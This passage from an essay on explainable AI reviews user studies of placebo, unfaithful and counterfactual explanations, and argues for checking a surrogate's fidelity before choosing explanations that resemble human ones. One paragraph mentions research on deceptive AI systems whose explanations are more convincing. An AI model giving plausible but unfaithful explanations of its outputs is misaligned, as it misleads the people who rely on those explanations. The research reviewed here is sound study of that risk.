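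With ten people per group, chance could account for the difference in salads (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The app was also a mock-up, so even the "real" explanations didn't describe a working algorithm. Eiband and colleagues still make a good case for including a placebo group, since otherwise an effect may come from the mere presence of an explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations of an agent's failures or no explanation, so a difference between the groups could come from what the explanations said or simply from being given one.

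A larger experiment measured learning as well as approval. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best ages for claiming Social Security, the US state pension, in a series of invented cases. During practice, one group read informative explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group read placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

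| Group | Average error in test |
|---|---|
| Informative explanations | 2.52 years |
| Placebo explanations | 3.05 years |
| No explanation | 2.87 years |

The informative explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the placebos (p = 0.003). Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and people's satisfaction was almost unrelated to their errors (a correlation of −0.07). Judged by satisfaction alone, the two kinds of explanation would have seemed equally good.

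Placebos don't always increase approval. In the same experiment, people who read them were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who read nothing. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier.

The evidence on false explanations is also mixed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs were winners. Fewer of these people followed the AI than in a group given no explanations. The title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) states a contrary result, but that study compared deceptive AI systems with honest ones. An experiment on causal surrogates therefore needs to measure whether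 its false explanations make people more or less likely to follow the AI.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Researchers in natural language processing call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge may base a legal decision on reasoning the model never used.

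They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject explanations written by people as a standard, because these reflect what people think a model should do. People can be wrong even about themselves. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for the choices. So even if an explanation closely matches human ones, that is no evidence that it is true.

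Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to how well people perform with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. A prediction test with interventions is less vulnerable to this problem, because the random highlights would be little help to users who had to say what the system would do after someone deleted the highlighted words.

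A good score in that test can still come from common sense, so researchers should also measure fidelity without people. They can make the same input changes for the surrogate and the system, then compare the outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that all faithfulness measures are proxies that depend on different assumptions, so it makes sense to use more than one. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unrealistic and recommend measuring its degree for particular tasks or groups of inputs. In the matched experiment, the most relevant figure would be the surrogate's fidelity on the cases participants see.

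### Taking facts about a model for facts about the world

An explanation can be true of a system and still give people a false belief about something else. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group saw no AI system. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earns less than £30,000. A third group also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

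The people who read counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). But they did not consider the factors significantly better predictors of salary than the people who saw only the prediction did (p = 0.36). The counterfactuals seem to have changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, rather than what they thought was associated with one. The effect did not appear for the degree or for working in a different sector, both of which people already recommended strongly.

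Tešić and Hahn then tested a remedy on 271 people. Some read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations rather than the causes of a higher salary. Among people who read counterfactuals, the note weakened the recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. The note may not remove the whole error, because without it, people who saw only the prediction still recommended the changes more strongly than people who saw no AI system (p = 0.02). The experiments also measured advice, and someone might recommend an office plant because it can do no harm, without believing that it raises salaries.

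A causal surrogate would need a different note. If it describes the system's behaviour, the causes it identifies are causes of the system's output. Adding a plant to Tom's record might change the prediction without changing his salary. Calling such an explanation "causal" could make people more likely to think it describes causes in the world, though these experiments did not test that. The matched experiment should therefore ask people both what the system would predict after a change and what would happen in the world. For the pneumonia model, someone who understood the explanation would say that removing asthma from a patient's record raises the predicted risk, but that asthma itself is still dangerous.

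### Using resemblance after checking fidelity

Resemblance is still useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to use, and suggest having language models translate them into ordinary words. They insist that this can't replace faithfulness, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The translation can also leave out causes or invent them, so they recommend checking the final text as well.

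Developers could therefore check fidelity first and use resemblance only to choose among the explanations that pass. In the first loan example, the applicant would have reached the threshold with $5,000 more in the bank. She would also have reached it with a salary $10,000 higher if she saved 30% of the raise, because the rule counts both the raise and five times the $3,000 saved. Both explanations are accurate under the example's assumptions, so the bank can give her the one a loan officer would be more likely to mention.

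This works only when at least one true explanation sounds natural. Players rejected the explanation about an odd number of soldiers even though it gave the real cause, and any explanation they found more believable would probably have been false.
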